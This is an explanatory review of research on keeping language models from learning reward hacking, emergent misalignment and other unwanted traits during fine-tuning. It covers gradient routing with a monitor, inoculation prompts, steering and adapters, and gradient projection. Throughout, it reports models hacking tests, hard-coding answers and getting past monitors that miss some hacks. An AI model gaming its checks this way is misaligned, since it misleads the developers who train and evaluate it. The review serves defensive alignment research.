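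The monitor's recall was also lowered so that it flagged only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the detectable hacks. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every level, and often reduced it considerably even at 10%, though often with a lower task score.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to penalties at the lowest monitor recall, 10%. In three of the environments, the bonus for hacking can reach 0.3. The penalty was fixed at 2, so at 10% recall it subtracted only 0.2 on average from the reward for a detectable hack, and hacking still increased the total reward. A penalty of 5 would have subtracted 0.5, more than the maximum bonus. It wouldn't have reduced the hacks that the monitor never catches, but it might have reduced the others.

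### A supervised test with one hack in five labelled

In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models doing programming tasks over many turns. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and a random fifth of those were labelled. Filtering out the labelled recordings still left hacks in about 44% of the training set. GRAFT's anchors were a random 1% of the unlabelled data, including hacks. Hacks in the anchors are less risky here than in reinforcement learning, where they could earn reward and spread.

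They tested the models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told the model to look for ways to cheat. With the prompt, the results were:

| Training | Tasks with hacking |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Perfect filtering of all hacks | about 30% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also matched perfect filtering on the share of tasks solved honestly. But the researchers point out that a model that ignores an explicit instruction to look for loopholes isn't necessarily better, since a developer might want to use such an instruction to test for them. GRAFT also hacked less than a model trained on no hacks, which is odd. One possible reason is that the forget adapter pushed strongly towards hacking during training, and the retain adapter learned to counteract it on the honest examples. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave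 a bias against hacking, so routing would have done more than keep hacks out of the retained weights.

Without the prompt, the methods were hard to tell apart. Hacking exceeded about 5% of tasks only with no intervention or when the labelled hacks were filtered out. Gradient ascent, which reverses the gradient on labelled hacks instead of dropping it, stayed below that level at the best of several strengths the researchers tried. So did inoculation prompting and even the two adapters without routing. Those adapters also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

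Every result comes from a single training run. Finding no hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 30%. The labelled hacks were a random sample, so this experiment provides little evidence about a monitor that consistently misses certain kinds of hacks.

### Three possible explanations

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why routing flagged hacks might also prevent the model from learning the missed ones.

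Undetectable hacks may stay rare because the model has less reason to explore once it earns full reward with a detectable one. If every response in a group earns a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't reinforce a newly discovered hack. This fits Countdown-Code, where the undetectable hacks never became common. A penalty has the opposite effect because it removes the reward for the detectable hack, which makes the others more attractive. But reduced exploration can't explain the supervised experiment, where the training data was fixed, or the small environments in which the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

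**Inoculation.** If the forget adapter already makes the hacks that the monitor misses likely, those hacks produce smaller gradients, as in Cloud and colleagues' account of absorption. To test whether this effect was enough on its own, the researchers trained a forget adapter on the labelled hacks, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the rest. GRAFT did better than this fixed adapter in the supervised experiment, which suggests that something else also contributes, but the evidence is weak because each method was run only once.

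Ward and colleagues use "absorption" only for cases where a larger share of each update goes into features that the forget adapter already has. They consider their own evidence weak. In exploratory tests in small environments, gradient sizes didn't differ between the adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found for Spanish and English.

These explanations predict different failures. If GRAFT works mainly by reducing exploration, it will fail when undetected hacks earn more than detected ones. If it depends on inoculation or absorption, it will fail when the two kinds of hack have little in common.

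### When routing fails

In one experiment, detected hacks were a poor substitute for missed ones. Ward and colleagues swapped the hacks the monitor could detect with those it couldn't in a small environment based on addition, and the model trained with GRAFT then hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap made little difference in two other environments, probably because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks.

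The most common drawback is a lower task score than with a penalty, probably because deleting the forget adapter also removes some of what the model learned from honest responses. On four other prompt formats, the Countdown-Code model hacked no more than the original model, but deleting the forget adapter lowered its task score by 3 to 7 points.

Anchors are meant to limit this loss. Without them, task performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six small environments and below the original model's level in another. Anchors mattered much less in Countdown-Code, but Ward and colleagues suspect they would become critical there too in longer training.

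Routing also can't teach the task if every response is a hack. GRAFT leaves the rewards unchanged, so if hacking is easier than solving the problem, the model may stop producing honest solutions for the retain adapter to learn from. This happened in a harder version of a number-sorting environment, because the model could no longer distinguish the prompts on which hacks would be rewarded. A penalty on detected hacks did slightly better because it made honest sorting worth learning on more of the prompts. Developers can combine the two methods by using one monitor for penalties and another for routing.

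It is unclear how often GRAFT would be the better choice in practice. Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, and didn't measure how common such cases are. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules, whereas the judges that worked best for Wong and colleagues were language models set to flag many responses, including some honest ones. With routing, each false alarm sends an honest solution into the adapter that the developer will delete. The recall experiments varied only the share of hacks that the monitor missed, so they don't show how much harm false alarms would do.

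### The missing comparison with projection

No study appears to test both gradient projection and routing on the same task. The GRAFT experiments don't include gradient projection, and Deng and colleagues didn't compare their projection method with routing.

The closest available comparison is between projection and filtering. Deng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 24,379 mathematics problems, with the same kind of loophole. Projection scored higher, with a true reward above 0.5 after two passes through the data, compared with a true accuracy of 37.1% for filtering with GRIFT. But the first figure comes from problems without the loophole, and the second counts only correct answers that stay correct when the leaked answer is wrong. Projection also began with a few training steps on clean data, whereas filtering began from a model that had already started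 to hack.

Projection onto trusted directions doesn't use a monitor, so it treats detectable and undetectable hacks alike. GRAFT's anchor environment could supply the clean data that projection needs, so researchers could test both methods on Countdown-Code with the same LeetCode problems.

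## Can a behaviour be redirected without labelling the training examples?

GRAFT needs a monitor to flag at least some of the bad responses. Inoculation prompting, preventative steering and inoculation adapters treat every training example the same way, so nobody has to label the data. With these three methods, the developer must still know which behaviour to guard against. GRASP avoids this requirement by looking for the unwanted direction in a discarded fine-tune.

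### Why supplying a behaviour slows its learning

All three methods add something that produces the behaviour during training and remove it before deployment. This slows learning for the reason Cloud and colleagues give for absorption. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the gradient on that token's score shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1. But for absorption, the forget parameters must first learn the behaviour from labelled examples.

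Suppose the model chooses between two continuations, and only one shows the behaviour. If z is that continuation's lead in score, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The main weights start with a lead of −2.2, so p is 0.1. A removable component adds 4.4, which raises p to 0.9. If every example shows the behaviour and training stops at p = 0.95, the main weights raise the lead by 5.1 without the component but only by 0.7 with it. After the developer removes the component, p is 0.19 instead of 0.95. Continuing to p = 0.99 takes almost nine times as many steps and weakens the protection, so that p is 0.55 after removal.

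If only a share q of the examples shows the behaviour, the average push on the lead is q − p. At q = 0.5, the push is +0.4 without the component and −0.4 with it, so adding the component makes training move the main weights away from the behaviour.

This toy model assumes that whatever the main weights learn with the component in place carries over after the component is removed, which often isn't true in practice.

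### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on programming exercises in which every answer was hard-coded to pass the one visible test. They added an instruction to write such code to each training prompt, then tested the model without it. All four versions of this instruction led to more correct solutions and less hacking than ordinary fine-tuning. With two of them, the model solved more problems than before training, even though the training data contained no honest solutions. It had presumably still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

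Wichers and colleagues attribute the effect to the model being under less pressure to learn behaviour that the prompt already elicits. In four other tests, the more strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour before training, the better it protected the model from learning that behaviour, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. But the coding experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because none of the prompts made the untrained base model hack. The model may have learned early in training to connect the instruction with hacking.

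Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against emergent misalignment. Telling GPT-4.1 during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code, while the model still learned to write such code. They suggest the same effect explains why Betley and colleagues saw no emergent misalignment when users asked for insecure code for teaching. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production-scale reinforcement learning.

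The main side effect of inoculation prompting is that the model may learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. Desired traits can also become conditional and appear less often under ordinary prompts. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt from example to example restores them, but also brings back more of the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute both the prompt-triggered misbehaviour and the weaker desired traits to using the same prompt for every example.

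Tan and colleagues found that even a system prompt telling the model that it writes *secure* code could trigger misalignment in their inoculated models. Small changes in wording also matter. In a test on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Two of their six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to. Preliminary experiments also suggested that longer training weakens the protection, as in the toy model.

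### Preventative steering

Preventative steering supplies the behaviour through the model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 together with persona vectors. To calculate the vector for a trait, they average the activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that show the opposite. During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of this vector to the activations, and the finished model runs without it. (Drake and Eberstadt's steering, which backfired, subtracted the persona direction instead.)

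In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared steering and inoculation prompts on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on moderately or extremely malicious answers, and a judge scored how evil its new answers were from 0 to 100.

| Training | Moderate data | Extreme data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.3 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompts | 2.0 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 |

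For a fair comparison, Grant and colleagues chose strengths at which both methods interfered about equally with a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. When all the malicious answers were in capitals, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% with the prompts and 50.8% with steering. Stronger settings prevented almost all the malicious behaviour but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

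The vector's content matters, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice in place. A neutral prompt was similarly ineffective, so conditionalization alone can't explain why inoculation prompts work.

Steering was much better than the prompts at removing malice that the model had already learned. Grant and colleagues continued training a model on the extreme data it had already been trained on. Compared with continued training without a defence, steering lowered the model's score by 61.0 points and the prompts lowered it by 0.7.

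A smaller gradient can slow learning, but it can't remove a trait. Steering apparently does more by pushing the model beyond what the data shows, as in the toy example where the push turned negative. Along the persona vector, steering changed the gradient from strengthening the trait to weakening it, while the prompts brought the gradient close to zero. The prompts also lowered the training loss, whereas steering could raise it. The reversal is only part of the explanation, because when Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the persona vector, steering still gave some protection and the prompts worked as well as before.

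Steering can also change other behaviour unintentionally. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that teaches them to make up facts. At the strongest steering setting, all three still scored at least 70% for making up facts. Yet the success rate of harmful requests fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 72.3% to 4.4% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fine-tuning data had weakened refusals, so steering may have mostly undone that damage.

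Sycophancy data produced smaller and less consistent changes. On the Llama model, the success rate of the same harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores hardly moved in either experiment, so they did not reveal these changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

### Inoculation adapters

A prompt can't elicit something the model is unable or unwilling to do. Riché and colleagues therefore use a LoRA adapter to produce the behaviour. They train it on examples that show only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns from the real data. Only the second adapter goes into the finished model. The examples of the unwanted trait can come from an unrelated dataset, and adapters trained on closely matched examples worked no better.

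One test used 50,000 French answers written in a cipher to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The aim was to teach the model to answer in French without teaching it the cipher. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model began to learn the cipher. The quality of its decoded French rose from close to zero after 5,000 examples to about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting failed to prevent this, since the original model couldn't follow an instruction to use the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training examples contained no unencoded French.

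Riché and colleagues tested nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits. A frozen adapter with random weights had no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait worked less well than one trained on the relevant trait. On average, inoculation adapters suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than prompts or steering but preserved less of the wanted trait. Two gated variants, which learn when to weaken the inoculation adapter, preserved more but suppressed less. The confidence intervals are too wide to show how large any advantage is, and Riché and colleagues designed three of the nine tests to be hard for prompting.

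A KL penalty did worst, although it gave one of the best trade-offs in Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment. The aim in that experiment was to keep bad advice from spreading beyond medicine. Here the desired trait had to spread to new prompts, and the penalty discourages any spread.

In three tests where inoculation prompting left hidden triggers, the basic adapter left none that the researchers could detect, though the gated variants left some. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* lists further limits: direct requests often elicit more of the unwanted trait than they do from a model trained on clean data, and nobody has tested the method in reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues did test prompting and steering in reinforcement learning, and both reduced hacking less than GRAFT did when every prompt had a loophole.

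### Routing with a steering vector

Routing could work without labels if a steering vector could replace the monitor. A small 2026 experiment tried this with Qwen3-4B on Wong and colleagues' LeetCode problems, where the model can overwrite the tests. The researcher calculated the vector from about 20 pairs, each with a hack and an honest solution. Training then routed responses that lined up with the vector to a removable adapter.

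The researcher added four ready-made hacks to each batch of about 32 responses for the first 30 steps, so that the run would finish in 5 hours on a single GPU instead of more than 40. Without routing, the final model hacked on 32% of the test prompts. With routing, it hacked on none of them once the removable adapter was gone. But a direction computed from pairs about vampires and werewolves worked just as well, and even a random direction lowered the rate to 9%.

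This happened because the ready-made hacks came from a separate source, while Qwen3-4B wrote all the other responses itself. A direction only had to pick up some difference between the two sources, even one unrelated to cheating.

The researcher then scored each direction as a classifier of hacks, using only responses the model had written itself. The score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the direction flags), giving more weight to precision.

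| Source of the direction | Activations between layers | Weight gradients | Inside the adapter | Adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pairs written by the model | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires and werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fitted to true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No direction found without labels scored above 0.5. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.45 would match the best of these scores, and most of the responses it flagged would not be hacks. For weight gradients, pairs about vampires and werewolves scored higher than the hand-written coding pairs. At the adapter output, the direction fitted to true labels scored lower than one found without them, which suggests the scores are noisy.

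The researcher next used the pairs only to set the starting weights of two adapters, one leaning towards hacks and the other towards honest solutions. Both adapters then trained on every response. The researcher hoped that absorption would collect the hacking in the first adapter. After 30 steps, the hacking rate was 0.529 with both adapters active and 0.195 after the researcher removed what the first had learned, a reduction of 63%.

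A control that swapped the two starting directions ended with almost the same hacking rate, 0.22. The evaluation used 32 prompts, so the two rates differ by less than one prompt. Most of the reduction may therefore come from deleting half of the recent training, which also lowered hacking in Ward and colleagues' control without routing. The model left after the deletion solved only 17% of the problems, and the swapped control solved 15%.

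### Why a direction can steer but not sort

A steering vector only has to change the model's behaviour on average, and the developer can increase its strength as needed. A classifier has to get individual responses right, so the difference between hacks and honest answers must be large compared with the variation within each group.

Suppose responses vary along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and hacks lie on average 1 unit further along it than other responses. Adding 5 units moves every response well into the hacking range. But a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies only 69% of each group correctly. If 10% of responses are hacks, only about 20% of the responses it flags are hacks.

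The paired responses used to find a direction differ mainly in whether they cheat. Real responses also differ in length, approach and the problem they address, and these differences add variation along the direction.

Raising the threshold to 2 units above the average honest response increases precision to 44%, but the classifier then catches only 16% of the hacks. GRAFT often reduced hacking considerably even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the detectable hacks, but those flags contained no false alarms. With this classifier at this threshold, more than half of the responses sent to the removable adapter would be honest.

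## Why can a behaviour return after its direction has been projected out?

Projection keeps the weights from moving along a chosen direction. The behaviour can still return if that direction only roughly matches the one that produces the behaviour, if the task needs the same direction, if the right direction changes as the model trains, or if the optimizer alters the step after projection.

### A direction that is nearly right

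Suppose that the strength s of a behaviour depends on how far the weights have moved along a unit vector b, and that the developer removes a slightly different unit vector u. Call the cosine between them c = u·b. Without projection, training pushes the weights along b. Projection changes that push to b − cu, so the progress along b falls to a fraction

(b − cu)·b = 1 − c²

of what it was. At c = 0.9 this is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the behaviour needs about 5.3 times as many steps to reach the same strength.

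| Cosine between removed and true direction | Angle | Learning speed left | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% | 1.3 times as many |
| 0.7 | 46° | 51% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 50 times |

This calculation assumes small, plain gradient steps, fixed directions u and b, and no other influence on s, but the push doesn't have to be constant. If the loss depends only on s, its gradient always lies along b, so projection slows learning by the same factor at every point. s therefore follows the same learning curve more slowly and ends at the same value. At c = 0.9, the weights must move 2.3 times as far to reach that value, so weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, would stop the behaviour somewhat earlier on the curve.

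Removing several perpendicular directions leaves a fraction 1 − (c₁² + c₂² + …) of the behaviour's original speed, where each c is the cosine between a removed direction and the true one. Adding a second direction with a cosine of 0.4 cuts the remaining speed from 19% to 3%. But if ten perpendicular changes contribute equally to the behaviour, removing one leaves 90%. Poor matches have the largest effect on the speed that remains. If ten weight matrices contribute equally, and the removed component has a cosine of 0.99 with the true one in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, the behaviour keeps 12% of its speed, compared with 2% if all ten matched equally well.

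GRASP's first theorem gives a lower bound on this cosine. In the earlier example, where the bound was 0.9, the theorem allows up to 19% of the persona's learning speed to survive. The proof of the second theorem underestimates the length of the remaining persona gradient. It treats the length as proportional to 1 − c, which is 0.1 with c = 0.9, but the length is √(1 − c²), or 0.44.

This picture could explain why the labelled direction suppressed misalignment for one epoch and failed after two, but probably only if that direction was a poor match for the persona's. At a cosine of 0.9, two epochs with projection would teach the model as much of the persona as 0.38 ordinary epochs. That is unlikely to bring back most of the misalignment, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that it appears late in training. At a cosine of 0.5, the same two epochs would teach as much as 1.5 ordinary ones. Alternatively,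 the model may have found new routes to the persona, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest. A linear calculation leaves these out.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from GRASP's success. At a cosine of 0.9, three epochs would have the effect of only 0.57 ordinary epochs, so a run of ten or more epochs would be a much harder test.

Developers can't be sure how close a match to expect. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested published methods for locating a model's "safety region", the parameters that matter most for refusing harmful requests. They ran each method on ten datasets of harmful requests, then divided the number of parameters selected every time by the number selected at least once. This ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and 0.01 in the worst case.

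Requiring all ten datasets to agree is strict, and random selection would score almost zero, so the methods do find something real. But an overlap of 0.6 between two equally large sets means they share 75% of their parameters. If the behaviour's gradient were spread evenly over one set and the other were frozen, the model would still learn the behaviour at a quarter of the original speed. Li and colleagues also excluded the parameters that mattered for ordinary requests. For a method that selects neurons, the overlap on Llama-2-7B then fell from 0.62 to 0.16, so much of what the datasets agreed on was not specific to safety.

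### When the task needs the same direction

When the task and the behaviour share a direction, projecting it out slows the learning of both. Suppose the removed direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the behaviour's direction and 0.8 with the task's. The model then learns the task at 36% of the original speed, so it needs 2.8 times as many steps. If learning the task adds nothing to the behaviour, the behaviour reaches 53% of its ordinary fine-tuning strength by the end of this longer run. The developer could instead remove fewer directions, but that also lets more of the behaviour through.

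In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested how far safety and usefulness share directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the weight change that turned each base model into its aligned version and used the change's top output directions in every matrix as a candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate by fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers.

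Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful answers. After training, they split the new weight change into parts inside and outside the candidate subspace, and added back only one of them. As controls, they used directions picked at random from the same decomposition and directions from a random matrix. GPT-4o-mini scored responses to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

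The table shows what happened to three Qwen models trained on the mixture when the researchers kept only the part of the weight change that lay in half of all directions.

| Part of the weight change kept | 1.5B: maths | 1.5B: harm | 3B: maths | 3B: harm | 7B: maths | 7B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 47% | 1.55 | 61% | 1.47 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Top half of alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 | 65% | 1.69 | 75% | 1.60 |
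| Random half of alignment directions | 53% | 1.63 | 64% | 1.62 | 76% | 1.46 |
| Half of the directions from a random matrix | 52% | 1.68 | 64% | 1.57 | 75% | 1.48 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 | 73% | 1.99 | 81% | 1.96 |

The top alignment directions usually had more effect than random ones on both scores. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions in which any change to the weights has a large effect. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model fit this conclusion less well. The top half of its directions kept 45% of the rise in harmfulness but only one of the seven points gained in mathematics, while a random matrix's directions kept 27% of the rise and also one point.

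The reverse test, removing the top directions, is closer to an actual defence. It lowered harmfulness and mathematical ability together. Harmfulness fell at a similar rate to removing random directions, but mathematical ability fell faster, so choosing which directions to remove gave no advantage.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. The strongest overlap was between the harmful and the mathematical fine-tunes, and this held when they examined each layer separately or used DPO for the safety training. This is evidence against safety having its own subspace, because alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions and should therefore share that subspace.

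These results are strong evidence against taking a safety subspace from the difference between two whole models. That difference includes more than safety, because alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and even a base model trained only on safe answers learns to answer questions. The results are weaker evidence about directions found in other ways. For example, GRASP takes its component from a fine-tune on the flawed data itself, and SafeGrad uses the current gradient on harmful prompts.

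The interventions differ too. Ponkshe and colleagues removed at least 1% of each matrix's output directions (about 40 in a layer with 4,096 outputs), whatever the input, whereas GRASP blocks one input-output pair per matrix. Ponkshe and colleagues projected after training, so the model could not learn the mathematics another way. Projecting during training makes that possible, but it also lets the model learn the harmful behaviour another way.

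GuardSpace, a defence that works with inputs instead of outputs, shows that some separation is possible. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*. It applies NSPO's idea in reverse, recording each layer's inputs on harmful prompts and using a projector so that fine-tuning changes only how the layer responds to other inputs. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with 10% harmful examples. The resulting model gave unsafe responses to 3.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 52% when they removed only the projector. Accuracy was almost the same, at 28.0% and 28.6%.

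However, school mathematics and harmful requests probably produce quite different inputs. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* notes that orthogonal projection struggles most when the inputs of different tasks overlap. Fine-tuning a model on chemistry would be a harder case, because legitimate and dangerous chemistry questions have much in common.

### How curvature can turn a harmless gradient

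Fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first gradient has no effect on safety. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the curvature of the task loss. They use the Fisher information matrix F to measure how sensitive safety is to weight changes. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between the original model's safe answers and the changed model's is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small step damages safety most.

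Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ.
2. The fine-tuning gradient g is nearly perpendicular to those directions at the start.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, at a rate of at least γ.

If t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights move by

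−t g + ½t² (∇g) g + …

where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second does not, so the distance moved along them grows with t². Damage grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with t⁴. Doubling the length of training multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues offer this fourth-power law as an explanation for why safety can seem to collapse suddenly.

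A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how a behaviour can return. Let the safety loss be ½x² and the task loss −y − xy, and start at (0, 0). The task gradient there is (0, −1), so the first step changes only y. At (0, 0.1) the task gradient is (−0.1, −1), so the next step also raises x. After a short time t, y is about t, x is about t²/2, and the safety loss is about t⁴/8.

The law applies to the start of training, using plain gradient descent with very small steps. The main proof also assumes that the original model gives ideal safe answers, although Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough.

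The argument has a gap because the theorem about damage has an error term that grows with the cube of the distance moved, and early in training such a term can be larger than t⁴. Suppose the safety loss is instead ½(x − y²/2)², a valley with a curved floor. All three parts of the condition still hold at (0, 0), and training takes the same path as before. But that path now runs almost along the valley floor, so the safety loss grows only with t⁸. The condition guarantees that the weights will move along the originally sensitive directions, but not that the damage will follow the fourth-power law.

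The experiments don't test the law directly. Springer and colleagues estimated F from gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed to 4,096 dimensions. They found that a few eigenvalues dominated, partly because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each final weight change Δ.

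With full-parameter fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from the harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that an earlier method had selected for their harmful gradients. With LoRA adapters, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness.

The harm scores, again from 1 to 5, also varied widely between models. After LoRA training on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama's stayed at about 1.1. Differences in γ might explain this, but Springer and colleagues found that γ takes too much compute to calculate. They also didn't measure how harm grew with training time or train any model with projection.

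### Does curvature defeat projection?

Springer and colleagues argue that projection gives only temporary protection because curvature bends the path back into the sensitive directions. But their theorem describes training without projection. Let P be a fixed matrix that keeps only the part of a vector in the protected subspace. If a developer removes that part from every plain gradient step, the total movement inside the subspace after any number of steps is

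P(θ − θ₀) = −η Σ P(I − P)gₖ = 0

because P(I − P) = 0. Here θ₀ is the starting point and gₖ is the gradient at step k. Curvature may turn the gradient towards the subspace, but projection removes the new component at every step. In the example with the safety loss ½x², projecting out x keeps both x and the safety loss at zero, however long training lasts.

Curvature can therefore make an exact projection fail only if the sensitive subspace moves. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that developers would have to keep updating the projection. The subspace moves in the curved valley, for example. With x fixed at 0, y still grows to t, so the safety loss grows to t⁴/8. At y = 0.5, the sensitive direction has turned from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5). Its cosine with the removed direction is now 0.89, so the projection is no longer exact.

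Recalculating the direction at each step keeps the model close to the valley floor, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. Projection alone doesn't correct the error that builds up, but SafeGrad's rule can, because it also adds a newly calculated safety gradient to each update.

OGPSA's experiments suggest that the relevant directions move, since projection before DPO did little for factual accuracy when Sun and colleagues calculated the directions only once. *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to limit this movement by comparing the gradient subspace before and after a proposed step, then setting the maximum step length based on the change. The average cosine between the two subspaces can overstate the change, because directions that are mostly noise may seem to have turned even when the weights haven't moved.

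Other methods calculate the projector once and keep it fixed. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) applies such a projector to every weight update, and GuardSpace also uses one. On a set of harmful prompts, GuardSpace's rate of unsafe responses stayed close to its minimum through eight epochs. Without the projector, the rate passed 20% after six or seven epochs.

The guarantee behind these null-space methods, like NSPO's, doesn't depend on small steps, so curvature doesn't weaken it. But the guarantee is exact only for the prompts used to build the projector, and there must be enough of them to represent other harmful prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used 120 prompts, the model gave unsafe responses 24.8% of the time. With more than 220, the rate was 4% to 6%. Estimating the subspace poorly did far more harm here than any movement of the subspace over eight epochs.

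### When Adam undoes the projection

The proof that projection prevents drift assumes that the weight update is exactly the projected step, but Adam's rescaling can change that step's direction. Suppose a developer removes the direction (1, 1), and the projected gradient is (1, −1), so their inner product is 0. If the second parameter's past gradients have been twice as large as the first's, Adam may divide the entries by 1 and 2. The step becomes (1, −0.5), whose inner product with (1, 1) is 0.5, and about 10% of its squared length lies along the removed direction.

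This leakage can strengthen or weaken the behaviour, depending on the other gradients and Adam's scales. If it strengthens the behaviour, later gradients can't easily reverse it, because projection removes the correction too. If the removed direction involves only one parameter, such as (1, 0), nothing leaks, because that parameter's gradient is zero and stays zero when Adam divides it. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) solves the same problem in a different setting, where the loss doesn't change along certain directions, by projecting again after the division.

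Adam also averages each new gradient with past ones, and this running average, called momentum, can bring back a removed direction. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that projecting each new gradient is equivalent to projecting the momentum only if the old momentum has no component in the protected subspace. Adam commonly keeps 90% of the old average at each step, so 35% of an old component remains after ten steps. This matters most for methods that recalculate their directions, because the momentum still contains gradients that the new projection would have changed.

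LoRA adapters add a source of leakage that doesn't depend on Adam. Training changes the two thin matrices B and A, not their product. If G' is the projected gradient for the full weight matrix, a small plain step changes the product BA by about

−η (G'AᵀA + BBᵀG')

Multiplying G' by AᵀA or BBᵀ can restore the component that projection removed.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the combined leakage in the model they had trained on bad medical advice. For each of its 196 adapted matrices, they calculated how closely the final weight change ΔW matched the removed component:

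ρ = |u₁ᵀ ΔW v₁| / |ΔW|

A value of 1 would mean that the removed component makes up the whole change.

| Training | Mean ρ | Median ρ | Highest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.976 |
| GRASP | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.061 |

GRASP reduced the mean ρ by a factor of 49 and the median by a factor of 93, with at least an 18-fold reduction in every matrix. A random direction in a 1,500 by 1,500 matrix would give a ρ of about 0.0007, so some leakage occurred. But at a ρ of 0.015, the removed component accounts for only about 0.02% of the squared size of the weight change.

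This is good evidence that leakage was small in that run, which covered one small model and one epoch. It doesn't show that the removed component was the right one, because a behaviour that returns along a correlated direction would hardly change ρ. Leakage also seems unlikely to explain why the labelled direction failed, since GRASP used the same projection mechanism and didn't fail.

The optimizer has mattered more in other settings. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that agents learning a series of video games forgot the earlier ones when projected gradients went through Adam. Previous projection methods used plain gradient descent, which doesn't have this problem.

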